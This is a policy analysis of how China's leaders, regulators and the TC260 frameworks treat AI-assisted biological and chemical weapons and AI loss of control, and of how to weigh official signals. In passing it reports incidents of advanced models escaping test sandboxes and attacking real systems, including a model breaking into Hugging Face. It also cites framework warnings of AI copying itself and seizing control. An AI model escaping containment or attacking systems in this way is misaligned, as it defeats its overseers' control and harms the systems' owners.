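# Chinese government attitudes to catastrophic risks from AI and biological and chemical weapons

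## The risks, the institutions and how to read official signals

China is one of the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence and a party to both treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. In September 2024, its regulators published a national framework warning that AI might help someone build such weapons and that it could escape human control. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Foreign analysts disagree about how sincere these statements are. Some think the government is coming to share the worries of Western AI scientists, while others think it has adopted the language of safety but still puts political control first. Nobody outside the leadership can observe its attitudes directly,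 so analysts judge them by what officials say, to whom and in what kind of document, and by what they are then willing to give up.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person or group uses an AI system to make or spread a chemical or biological agent. The main concern is uplift, the extra ability the system gives an attacker beyond what textbooks, search engines and colleagues already offer. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese texts also use the term for dangerous knowledge that spreads too far. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition of the framework on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which is a worry about terrorists rather than about AI systems acting against people's wishes. A state weapons programme is a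 government's own work on banned arms, with or without AI.

Beijing's position differs for each of these risks. It is a potential victim of terrorists who use chatbots, so it has ordinary reasons to worry about them. It also sponsors the AI development that could end in loss of control, and caution there reduces its growth and standing. It is a possible offender on state weapons, and the United States has questioned its compliance with both the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Good evidence that Beijing is sincere about terrorism is therefore weak evidence that it is sincere about the other two risks.

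The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) differ most in how compliance is verified. The BWC, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because the same culture can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. It applies whatever the method of production, so it covers agents designed with AI. The BWC has no inspectors. Members exchange yearly declarations and may take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where China holds a veto. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The CWC, in force since 1997, bans use as well as possession, requires members to destroy their stocks and weapons plants, and lists dangerous chemicals in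 schedules, with rules for declaring them and allowing inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit declared military and industrial sites. A member may also demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has yet done so. China joined the BWC in 1984 and was an original member of the CWC.

### The several meanings of anquan

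The Mandarin word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators often write both. For example, *ChinAI #351*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, gives the title of a state think tank's study as "AI Safety/Security Research Report". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the Party's stock call for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI. Sheehan believes the phrase historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less to the technical safety of the systems.

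A single official list of AI risks can cover censorship, consumer protection and crime. The generative AI safety standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats discussion of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The survey of safety institutes found the same mixture in FlagEval, a testing platform run by the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where "maliciously slanders the CCP" is a category alongside help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 the authorities began to build another national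 safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) singled out data leaks and hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model states confidently, as the concerns.

China requires safety tests before an AI model's release, but readers can learn almost nothing about weapons from that fact without looking at the test questions. The term "biosecurity" needs similar care, because in Chinese law it covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources and invasive species as well as bioterrorism.

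Officials' use of the word anquan, which covers both safety and security, doesn't always hide indifference to catastrophic risk. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, cites the official study materials for the resolution of the Party's Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting in July 2024. According to Ng, these materials, which Xi co-edited, list AI anquan alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters, and call for forward-looking prevention. A concern with censorship wouldn't explain that grouping, which suggests concern about catastrophes. Ng also noted that censors already require developers to register their models and submit a safety self-assessment, and that a regulator who became worried about biological misuse could add questions about it to the same form.

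### Who speaks for the state

The Party holds the real power. Xi and the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee set the direction, Party commissions apply it in each field, and ministries and agencies write the rules. After Xi and President Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan mapped the agencies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, warning that outsiders have a poor view of their turf wars and that parts of the map are informed speculation.

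The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs, which puts it close to the top leadership. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Companies need a CAC review before they can offer generative AI to the public, and the 2024 survey judged that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably do it. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and draws on companies, universities and laboratories for its drafts. It has the expertise to describe a danger precisely but cannot make anyone act on it. In early 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, and the newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #26* took this as a sign that the subject was becoming a higher priority.

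Other civilian agencies focus on growth. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has quietly coordinated AI policy across ministries since 2023, though Sheehan could not establish how, or how well. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry and co-signs the CAC's regulations. It also houses a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models for companies. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. Because CAICT sits within the ministry, its reports are better evidence of the government's views than a professor's essay, but much weaker evidence than an MIIT order.

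The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI affairs across the ministry, so diplomats who specialise in weapons treaties also handle AI. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a ministry without the rank, budget or technical skill to direct the CAC, the planners or the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Diplomats who deny that China has a biological weapons programme therefore speak for a ministry that has no authority over the military that would run one, and that may not know what the military does.

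The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risk in the CAC's magazine in September 2026, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarised. A minister's signed article is a significant signal, but it also reflects the risks a security service is responsible for watching. The PLA answers to the Party's Central Military Commission through a separate channel. Since 2018 that commission has had teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Little can be learned about this military channel from civilian regulations.

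Experts outside the agencies have access to them but no authority. The best known group is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that includes CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It formed in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap": the people who can evaluate a model are not the ones who can stop it, and no Chinese body is clearly responsible for judging frontier risk. It says Washington has a version of this problem too. A gap in the Chinese system is therefore not always proof that nobody there cares about the risk.

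### Which documents bind

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out the formal hierarchy of legislation, from laws through the State Council's administrative regulations to local regulations and ministry rules. Party decisions are outside this hierarchy, but in practice they guide the laws and rules made within it. Ng ranks plenum resolutions among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks, although courts cannot fine companies for breaching them.

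| Document | Usual issuer | Whom it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Officials, who must turn it into policy |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone, within the law |
| Departmental rule | CAC, MIIT and other ministries | The firms and people in that field |
| Plan, opinion or guideline | State Council or ministries | Mainly officials; firms feel it through funding and inspection |
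| National standard | Standards bodies, with drafts from TC260 and others | Usually voluntary, unless a regulator asks for compliance |
| Technical framework | TC260 | Nobody directly |
| Think-tank report | CAICT, university institutes | Nobody |
| Newspaper comment | Party and commercial press | Nobody |

Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules. The main one for chatbots, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, requires providers to "adhere to core socialist values", as Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* notes. The AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which say the most about weapons and loss of control, rank far lower and are not binding. This is true even though China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited the third edition to "the Chinese government". Sheehan and Singer still think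 the frameworks deserve close study, because China tends to turn such guidance into standards and rules quickly.

Concerns raised in a technical document can be dropped from a more authoritative one. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on generative AI that advised developers to watch for "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but specified no tests for them. When the committee began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority, the first draft that May omitted the long-term risks. This may be only because nobody yet knew how to test for them. Still, someone who read only the February document would have overestimated how far the concern had reached into more authoritative texts.

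Newspaper commentary needs its own ranking because foreign reporters quote it more than any other signal, even though it is often the least meaningful. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites the former CIA analyst Alice Miller's rule that a comment has the authority of whoever issues it. An editorial in the *People's Daily* gives the view of the Party's Central Committee. Some bylines are pen names for institutions. Gitter's *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (2017) identifies "Guo Ping" as a pen name for the CAC. The *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the *People's Daily*, is famous but isn't authoritative in this sense. In 2026 it attacked a call by the American developer Anthropic to slow AI down as a "Cold War" tactic, which shows that Beijing lets people print this view but doesn't establish whether the Politburo agreed.

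### From words to policy

A concern can stall anywhere between a phrase and a sacrifice. Six steps mark the route:

1. Someone in the system names the risk. TC260 did so for both weapons misuse and loss of control in 2024.
2. Someone with authority names it. Xi's remark of July 2026 meets this standard for human control over AI, and a scholar's essay would not.
3. The leadership assigns the risk to a body with staff and money.
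4. Lawmakers or regulators create a legal duty, so that a company or laboratory breaks the law if it ignores the danger.
5. Officials enforce the duty with inspections, refusals and penalties.
6. The state accepts a real cost to itself. It might hold back a profitable model, admit foreign inspectors or publish embarrassing facts about an accident.

CnAISDA shows how a concern can fail at the third step. Its founding document mentions early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and its leaders include a former vice foreign minister and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. A year later, Asia Society noted that the network itself tested no models, although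 several of its members did.

If a step is missing, the government may not care, may lack the skill, or may be doing the work in secret, which is quite likely for anything that involves weapons. The steps can also happen out of order. Censorship rules gave the CAC a working system for registering models before any official had asked it to look for dangerous biology.

Some illustrative numbers show why the later steps count for more. Let "real concern" mean that the leadership would give up something it values to reduce the risk, and suppose an observer starts at a 50% probability that the concern is real. A leader then gives a speech about the danger. Leaders who only want to look responsible also give such speeches, so suppose the speech is 1.2 times as likely if the concern is real. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.2:1, and the probability to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Now suppose that instead of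 the speech, the state imposes a rule that means giving up something it values, and that this is 5 times as likely if the concern is real. The odds rise to 5:1 and the probability to 5/6, or about 83%. An observer who started at 20% would reach only 23% after the speech, but 56% after the rule.

Officials copy one another's phrases, so ten speeches are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Silence can also be stronger evidence than a speech. If leaders who care about a danger would mention it 90% of the time and leaders who don't would mention it 75% of the time, a mention has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, but silence lowers an observer's estimate of the chance that leaders care from 50% to about 29%.

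The ratio of 5 holds only if nothing else explains the rule. Pre-release review of chatbots takes Chinese companies time and money, but that burden is almost no evidence that the government is concerned about weapons, because a government that cared only about political speech would require the review anyway.

Specialists in Chinese politics can fairly object that this undervalues official statements. In a party-state, a phrase from senior leaders is an order, or at least the start of one. Ministries draft plans around it, and ambitious officials look for ways to show that they have heard it. Lingua Sinica's *People's Daily* describes repetition as "a crucial form of signaling and demonstrating power" in the Party's system. On this view, a speech by Xi has consequences because it commits the bureaucracy to do something.

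The objection holds when the words are addressed to people who must obey them and are definite enough that an official could be caught failing to comply. It is weaker for a speech to foreign guests, or for a formula such as "safe and controllable" that any ministry can satisfy with work it was already doing. The place of publication gives some indication of the audience. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 framework was mainly for domestic use, partly because the CAC launched it at China's own cybersecurity week, while diplomats took a different AI initiative to the United Nations a week later. The Third Plenum resolution falls between these cases. It was an instruction from the highest level to build an oversight system for AI safety, so it shouldn't be read purely as cheap talk. Yet when CnAISDA emerged seven months later, AI Frontiers judged it more a platform for talking to foreigners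 than a supervision system. An instruction like that might deserve a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability to 67%. Any further increase depends on what the agencies below do with the instruction.

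## What leaders and security ministries say

China's top leaders have spoken about AI risk since 2018, at first in general terms and recently in more specific ones. By 2026 the CAC was warning of "extreme" loss of control. Senior officials have been much vaguer about weapons. The published wording of the Party decisions and leaders' speeches below refers to risk, misuse or loss of control in general and doesn't mention an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack. The CAC came closest in September 2026, when one of its officials raised AI's effect on biology but described the danger as one of research ethics.

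### Before the Third Plenum

Xi told a Politburo study session in October 2018 to prevent AI's "potential risks" and keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable", according to *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a review of security policy in the CAC's magazine, 中国网信. In November 2021, by the same account, the Politburo discussed a national security strategy and called for better governance of "biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security". Such lists reflect Xi's "holistic" view of national security, which the government set out in a white paper in May 2025. Biosecurity and AI security are separate items in the 2021 list. A biological attack planned with a chatbot would fall under both, and the list doesn't specify which agency should prevent it.

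*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, June 2024) shows how little senior Chinese leaders had said by then about extreme risks. It collects public statements by officials and influential experts in both countries. Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with the term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, and added related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. They called their method subjective and didn't attempt full coverage, so their collection can't show how common any view was.

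The paper has seven Chinese quotations on safety and security, none of them from a national leader or minister. Four are from scientists, including one from Peking University researchers who thought an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. The other three are from one TC260 document, and two of those concern illegal or politically forbidden content. Three of the five quotations in the matching American group are from members of Congress. One of these, by four senators, warns that AI could help develop "biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons".

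Chinese institutions had not ignored biological and chemical weapons, although none of the Chinese quotations mentions them. The TC260 document of February 2024 also warned about AI helping people with such weapons, in a passage that Wasil and Durgin didn't quote. Their search terms were also better suited to finding worries about superintelligence than about terrorists. But the gap they found did exist among China's top leaders, who began to fill part of it a month later.

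### From the Third Plenum to Xi's Shanghai speech

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 covered AI safety in a single clause, which told officials to "establish an AI safety supervision system" and came directly after an instruction to strengthen cybersecurity institutions. The clause didn't define the dangers, so its meaning depended on who explained it. The study materials that Xi co-edited put AI safety beside natural disasters. That August, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen gave a narrower account to the Xinhua news agency. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and gave leaked personal data, fake information and breaches of intellectual property as examples of misuse. These are everyday harms, although the CAC is the agency most likely to block a dangerous model and its technical committee had already written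 about weapons.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he used the term "gray rhino", which means a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that he was referring to unchecked international competition over AI, though foreign commentary sometimes treats the remark as a warning about AI itself. Ding promised that China "will not engage in reckless international competition" and compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. He mentioned biology only to praise the United Nations' record in governing nuclear and biological matters as a model for AI.

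Concordia AI saw the phrase as a sign of heightened concern, because top officials rarely call anything a gray rhino and earlier uses in finance had coincided with government action. This is a fair point, but the comparison with finance has limits. Beijing can order its own banks to lend less, but it can't end an international race by itself. Ding was also speaking to foreign investors and politicians, and his warning supported China's standing complaint about American export controls without requiring any Chinese official to act.

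Two texts from the following month were addressed to Chinese officials. A revised national emergency plan, the first since 2005, listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, on 28 February, Xi led a Politburo session on public security that grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drugs, and called for prevention. In Concordia AI's summaries, neither text specifically mentions AI-assisted weapons. They are still better evidence of government attitudes than the Davos speech, because an emergency plan gives local governments something to prepare for.

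The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 was its first devoted to AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identified as the first official use of that phrase about AI. He also called for "systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". This was more definite than the Third Plenum's clause because it named systems that a ministry could build. Most of the published summary, however, was about development, including advanced chips, basic software, tax incentives and industrial uses. The summary contained no reference to biological or chemical misuse and no specific reference to generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision who had rarely discussed large models in public.

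Xi repeated the instruction at another study session in early 2026. This time he gave examples of the risks the systems were meant to address, which 中国网信 printed as "technological loss of control, ethical breaches, data abuse and other new types of risk". This is the clearest sign that the term "loss of control" had entered binding instructions. But the phrase covers technology in general, so an official could apply it to a runaway AI agent or to a gene-editing experiment.

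The current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, adds authority but little detail. The Party's Fourth Plenum made "coordinating development and security" one of the principles for the period. 财新网's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Caixin, describes how Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited the plan's provisions on modernising the national security system as the basis for stronger AI governance. The plenum's principle is broad enough to justify work on almost any risk, but it doesn't commit anyone to work on biological or chemical misuse.

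On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" He urged close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", roughly those that arise in the technology itself and those that follow from its use, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". A weapon made with AI's help would be a derivative risk, but the passages that official and foreign media quoted don't specifically mention such weapons.

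The human-control line wasn't new. Premier Li Qiang had told the same conference a year earlier that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Xi's adoption of it matters because lower officials can now cite him. He has since repeated it to President Trump, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But no government argues for AI that escapes human control, so a leader who wasn't worried could have said the same thing. Xi also had other aims in Shanghai. SCMP's *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026) led with his appeal against domination by a single country, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the speech, described the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch its own model of AI development.

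### The CAC on loss of control and biology

Six weeks after Xi's speech, the CAC gave a more concrete account of what might go wrong. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. The list is in 孙 (2026), in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, a report from state television that the *Guangming Daily* website carried:

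1. The technology has inherent flaws, such as opaque reasoning and biased training data.
2. Sudden gains in capability are undermining existing security methods, and "extreme loss-of-control risk" is emerging.
3. AI agents that can run commands on a user's computer are spreading quickly, and attackers can take them over.
4. People misuse AI in ways that damage social order and ethics.
5. Some countries practise "technological hegemony" through export controls and other means.

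Under the second heading, Wang referred to recent incidents in which advanced models escaped sandboxes, the closed environments developers use for testing, and attacked real systems. Wang said that extreme loss of control called for a high degree of vigilance. Wang, a regulator, was responding to incidents that had already happened, whereas earlier official texts had described a future AI that might seek power.

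Wang's remark about biology came under the fourth heading, between false information and job losses. Wang said that AI had lowered the barrier to entry in ethically high-risk fields such as biology and genetics, and might lead to research that crosses ethical limits. Wang did not mention weapons or chemistry. Concordia AI headlined its briefing on the subject "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The headline is accurate in that a lower barrier to entry is a form of uplift, but the harm Wang described was a breach of research ethics. That would fit an unauthorised experiment, such as the gene-edited babies that the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018, at least as well as it fits a terrorist's use of a pathogen.

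Two weeks later, a reporter directly asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could be used to make biological weapons. *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), has the spokesman Guo Jiakun's full reply, which did not mention biology. Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He added that China was working to prevent "abuse and malicious use" and pointed to the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which had come out the day before.

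Guo's avoidance of the question is more informative than most, because he had an approved text to draw on. The 2025 edition of the framework had openly named biological weapons, so the subject was evidently not taboo. Spokesmen avoid direct questions for many reasons, but the most likely one here is that biological weapons had not become part of the standard language that diplomats receive from above. Xi's phrase about intrinsic and derivative risks had, and Guo used it in the same reply.

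Much of what the CAC and its magazine warned about happened in the United States. 中国网信 described how an OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and how a Chinese open model then helped deal with the attack. It also described OpenAI's decision in August to slow some work on its Astra model, which might have reached a "critical" safety threshold. In neither example did the danger come from a Chinese model, although The Straits Times reported that China's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing sandbox in August. Under the fifth heading, Wang complained that unnamed countries fabricate test reports to smear other countries' models, a belief that would give a regulator reason to dismiss foreign evidence about the dangers of Chinese systems.

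### Chen Yixin's two articles

Chen Yixin, the head of the civilian intelligence service, discusses AI largely in terms of China's enemies. His essay of 15 April 2025 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, covered national security from terrorism to Taiwan. Only one paragraph was about technology. The only technology he named there was AI, whose growth he described as "explosive". He complained that advanced countries were blocking latecomers, and warned that new technologies could reshape civilisation and the balance of power. He called for better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

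Concordia AI thought the slogan suggested concern about losing control of AI, but Sheehan's view that the slogan is mainly about sovereign control fits the rest of Chen's paragraph better. Concordia AI's summary of the essay contained nothing specific about biological or chemical misuse.

Chen's article of 13 September 2026 was entirely about AI. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) called it a rare official article of its kind. Chen set out six risks, which are listed in his order in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. The first was to political security. He wrote that, with more than 500 million users of AI products in China, hostile forces could mass-produce rumours and deepfakes to attack the political system. The other five were cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopoly of the technology, disruption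 of social governance, and changes in warfare.

In the passage on cyberattacks, Chen treated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as marking a new stage in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and fights other AI. He wrote that such systems greatly reduce the skill and money an attacker needs, and that they create serious dangers for China's critical information infrastructure, meaning the networks behind services such as power and finance. Others make the same argument about AI lowering the barriers to biological weapons, but none of Chen's six headings covers biology or chemistry. None covers loss of control either, although he did mention opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions.

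*2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a blog that translates Chinese official writing, summarised the article as warning that AI can be used to create weapons, but did not specify which kinds. This may refer to Chen's sixth risk, on warfare, where he discussed how AI helped select targets in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

Chen's fear of American cyber tools is credible, because his ministry has to defend against them and the danger doesn't depend on any theory about future AI. Expressing it also has little political downside for the state, since it supports both self-reliance in technology and tighter control of information. The fear is some evidence of how Beijing regards a rival's AI, but very little evidence of how it regards the risks from its own.

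### The "Cold War" charge

The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down the most advanced AI to give society more time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed it. The *Global Times* replied with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to hold back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The foreign ministry also responded on 14 September, with what The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) described as a charge of fearmongering.

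Amodei had combined a slower pace of AI development, which ought to interest officials who believe AI might escape control, with restrictions on China. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". No Chinese government would welcome that, however much it feared runaway AI, so Beijing's rejection of the plan can be consistent with the CAC's call for vigilance two weeks earlier.

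The Chinese press had made the same complaint before this call for a slowdown. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked an Anthropic policy paper that had advised Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. So the hostility was at least partly aimed at containment. The *Global Times* editorial even used the danger of AI to argue against excluding China, claiming that this would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control".

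The two positions therefore don't contradict each other, and the rejection of Amodei's essay is almost no evidence of whether Beijing is sincere. China's leaders would have turned down an offer that left the country permanently behind whether or not they feared loss of control. A proposal to slow down on equal terms, without the chip controls, would be a better test, but Amodei hadn't made one. American leaders were no keener on slowing down. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed the warnings as exaggerated.

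The charge of fearmongering is more awkward for Beijing than the charge of Cold War tactics, because it is aimed at the warnings themselves. Guo linked it to rivalry between states. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026) reported him as saying that stoking fear, confrontation and ruthless competition would harm global AI governance. Still, an official who wanted Chinese companies to take loss of control seriously would have reason to avoid the word "fearmongering", since some in the industry already think the danger is remote. Thorbecke quoted Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel it. Ding's comparison with brakes doesn't rule out speeding up, since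 his point was that good brakes let a driver go faster.

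## How the national AI safety frameworks treat weapons and loss of control

China's leaders avoid naming biological and chemical weapons when they talk about AI, but TC260, a lower-level technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has named these weapons since 2024. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since then, during national cybersecurity week. Every edition sorts AI risks into categories and pairs them with technical and administrative remedies. The first edition had two categories, for risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use. The second added "derivative" risks to society, such as lost jobs, and the third edition kept all three categories. Because the structure has changed so little, differences in wording are easy to spot.

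### Weapons in the 2024 and 2025 editions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed weapons under the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". It clearly described uplift, warning that AI could greatly lower "the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to make or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. But the same item also covered cyber weapons, and it was one of 26 risks in the document.

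The drafters probably borrowed their wording, including the list of weapons, from the Chinese officials who control exports and have long worried about proliferation. China's export control rules have for years grouped sensitive goods as nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items, and they also use the term "dual-use items". Western lists usually include radiological weapons and leave out missiles.

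The weapons passage in the 2025 edition was longer and explained how the danger would arise. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) summarises it in English. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for material relevant to the user's question and passes it to the model. Terrorists or extremists could use such systems to learn how to design, make and use weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". Those regimes work largely by restricting materials, equipment and trained people. A model that can teach the necessary skills bypasses the restrictions on trained people, which is why TC260 wrote of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities".

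Sheehan and Singer thought this might be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that ordinary AI training takes in dual-use knowledge. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that the new edition had brought existential risks, including AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, "into policy considerations". Hong overstates how new this was, since the 2024 edition had already named the weapons. The new edition added an explanation of how the danger could come about, which is useful because writing a good test for it requires some idea of that.

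The frameworks' recommended safeguards developed less than their account of the risks. In 2024 TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of their training material. It also advised them to remove features that people might abuse, and to improve how they trace the end use of their systems to prevent people from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. Sheehan and Singer found the same instruction on training data in the 2025 edition.

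Filtering the training data is a sensible measure, especially for open-weight models. Anyone with a copy of such a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it is harder to add knowledge that the model never had. But much of what a weapon-maker needs to know also appears in ordinary medical and microbiological writing, so a filter strict enough to remove it also makes the model worse at medicine. The 2024 instruction is a single sentence that doesn't define sensitive data or name anyone to check that a developer has removed it.

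The retrieval tools described in 2025 also weaken this remedy. They fetch documents after training, so a model trained on perfectly clean data could still find a dangerous paper and explain it to the user. End-use tracing has a different gap, because a company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers but not how people use a copy on somebody else's computer.

The 2025 edition also introduced a scheme for grading risks, so that regulators could set stricter requirements for riskier systems. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the grade depends on where people use the system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The scheme has five levels, from low risk to "extremely serious" risk.

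This scheme suits accidents better than terrorism. An accident usually does more harm when more people depend on the system, but a terrorist needs only one copy of a capable model. An obscure biology model with a few hundred users would score low on scale, no matter how dangerous its advice was. A regulator who wanted to give it a high grade would have to let the other two factors outweigh scale.

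### What the third edition emphasises

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, and the official publicity was mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The release notice, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), described updated risk categories and remedies. A state television report, carried in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), covered data, open-source components and personal information. Neither mentioned weapons. This shows what officials wanted to publicise, but it doesn't show that the drafters had lost interest in weapons, because the 2024 edition had named them in only one item, which a short news report could easily have skipped.

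Cyberattacks are more prominent than in 2024, when they had one short item of their own and shared another with biological and chemical weapons. TC260 now gives them a separate heading and a boxed discussion of models that broke out of test environments. It warns that attackers can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in everyday language, and that an agent with a legitimate task might attack another system without being told to. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had expressed the same fears the day before.

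The third edition also expands the range of risks that officials should not tolerate. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In 2026 it added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). An AI-assisted pandemic would qualify, but so would many other disasters, and developers can't tell from the phrase what to test.

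### From a future danger to reported incidents

TC260 has treated loss of control as less hypothetical with each edition of its framework. In 2024 it listed loss of control last of 26 risks and classed it as an ethical problem that might arise "in the future". It wrote that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans".

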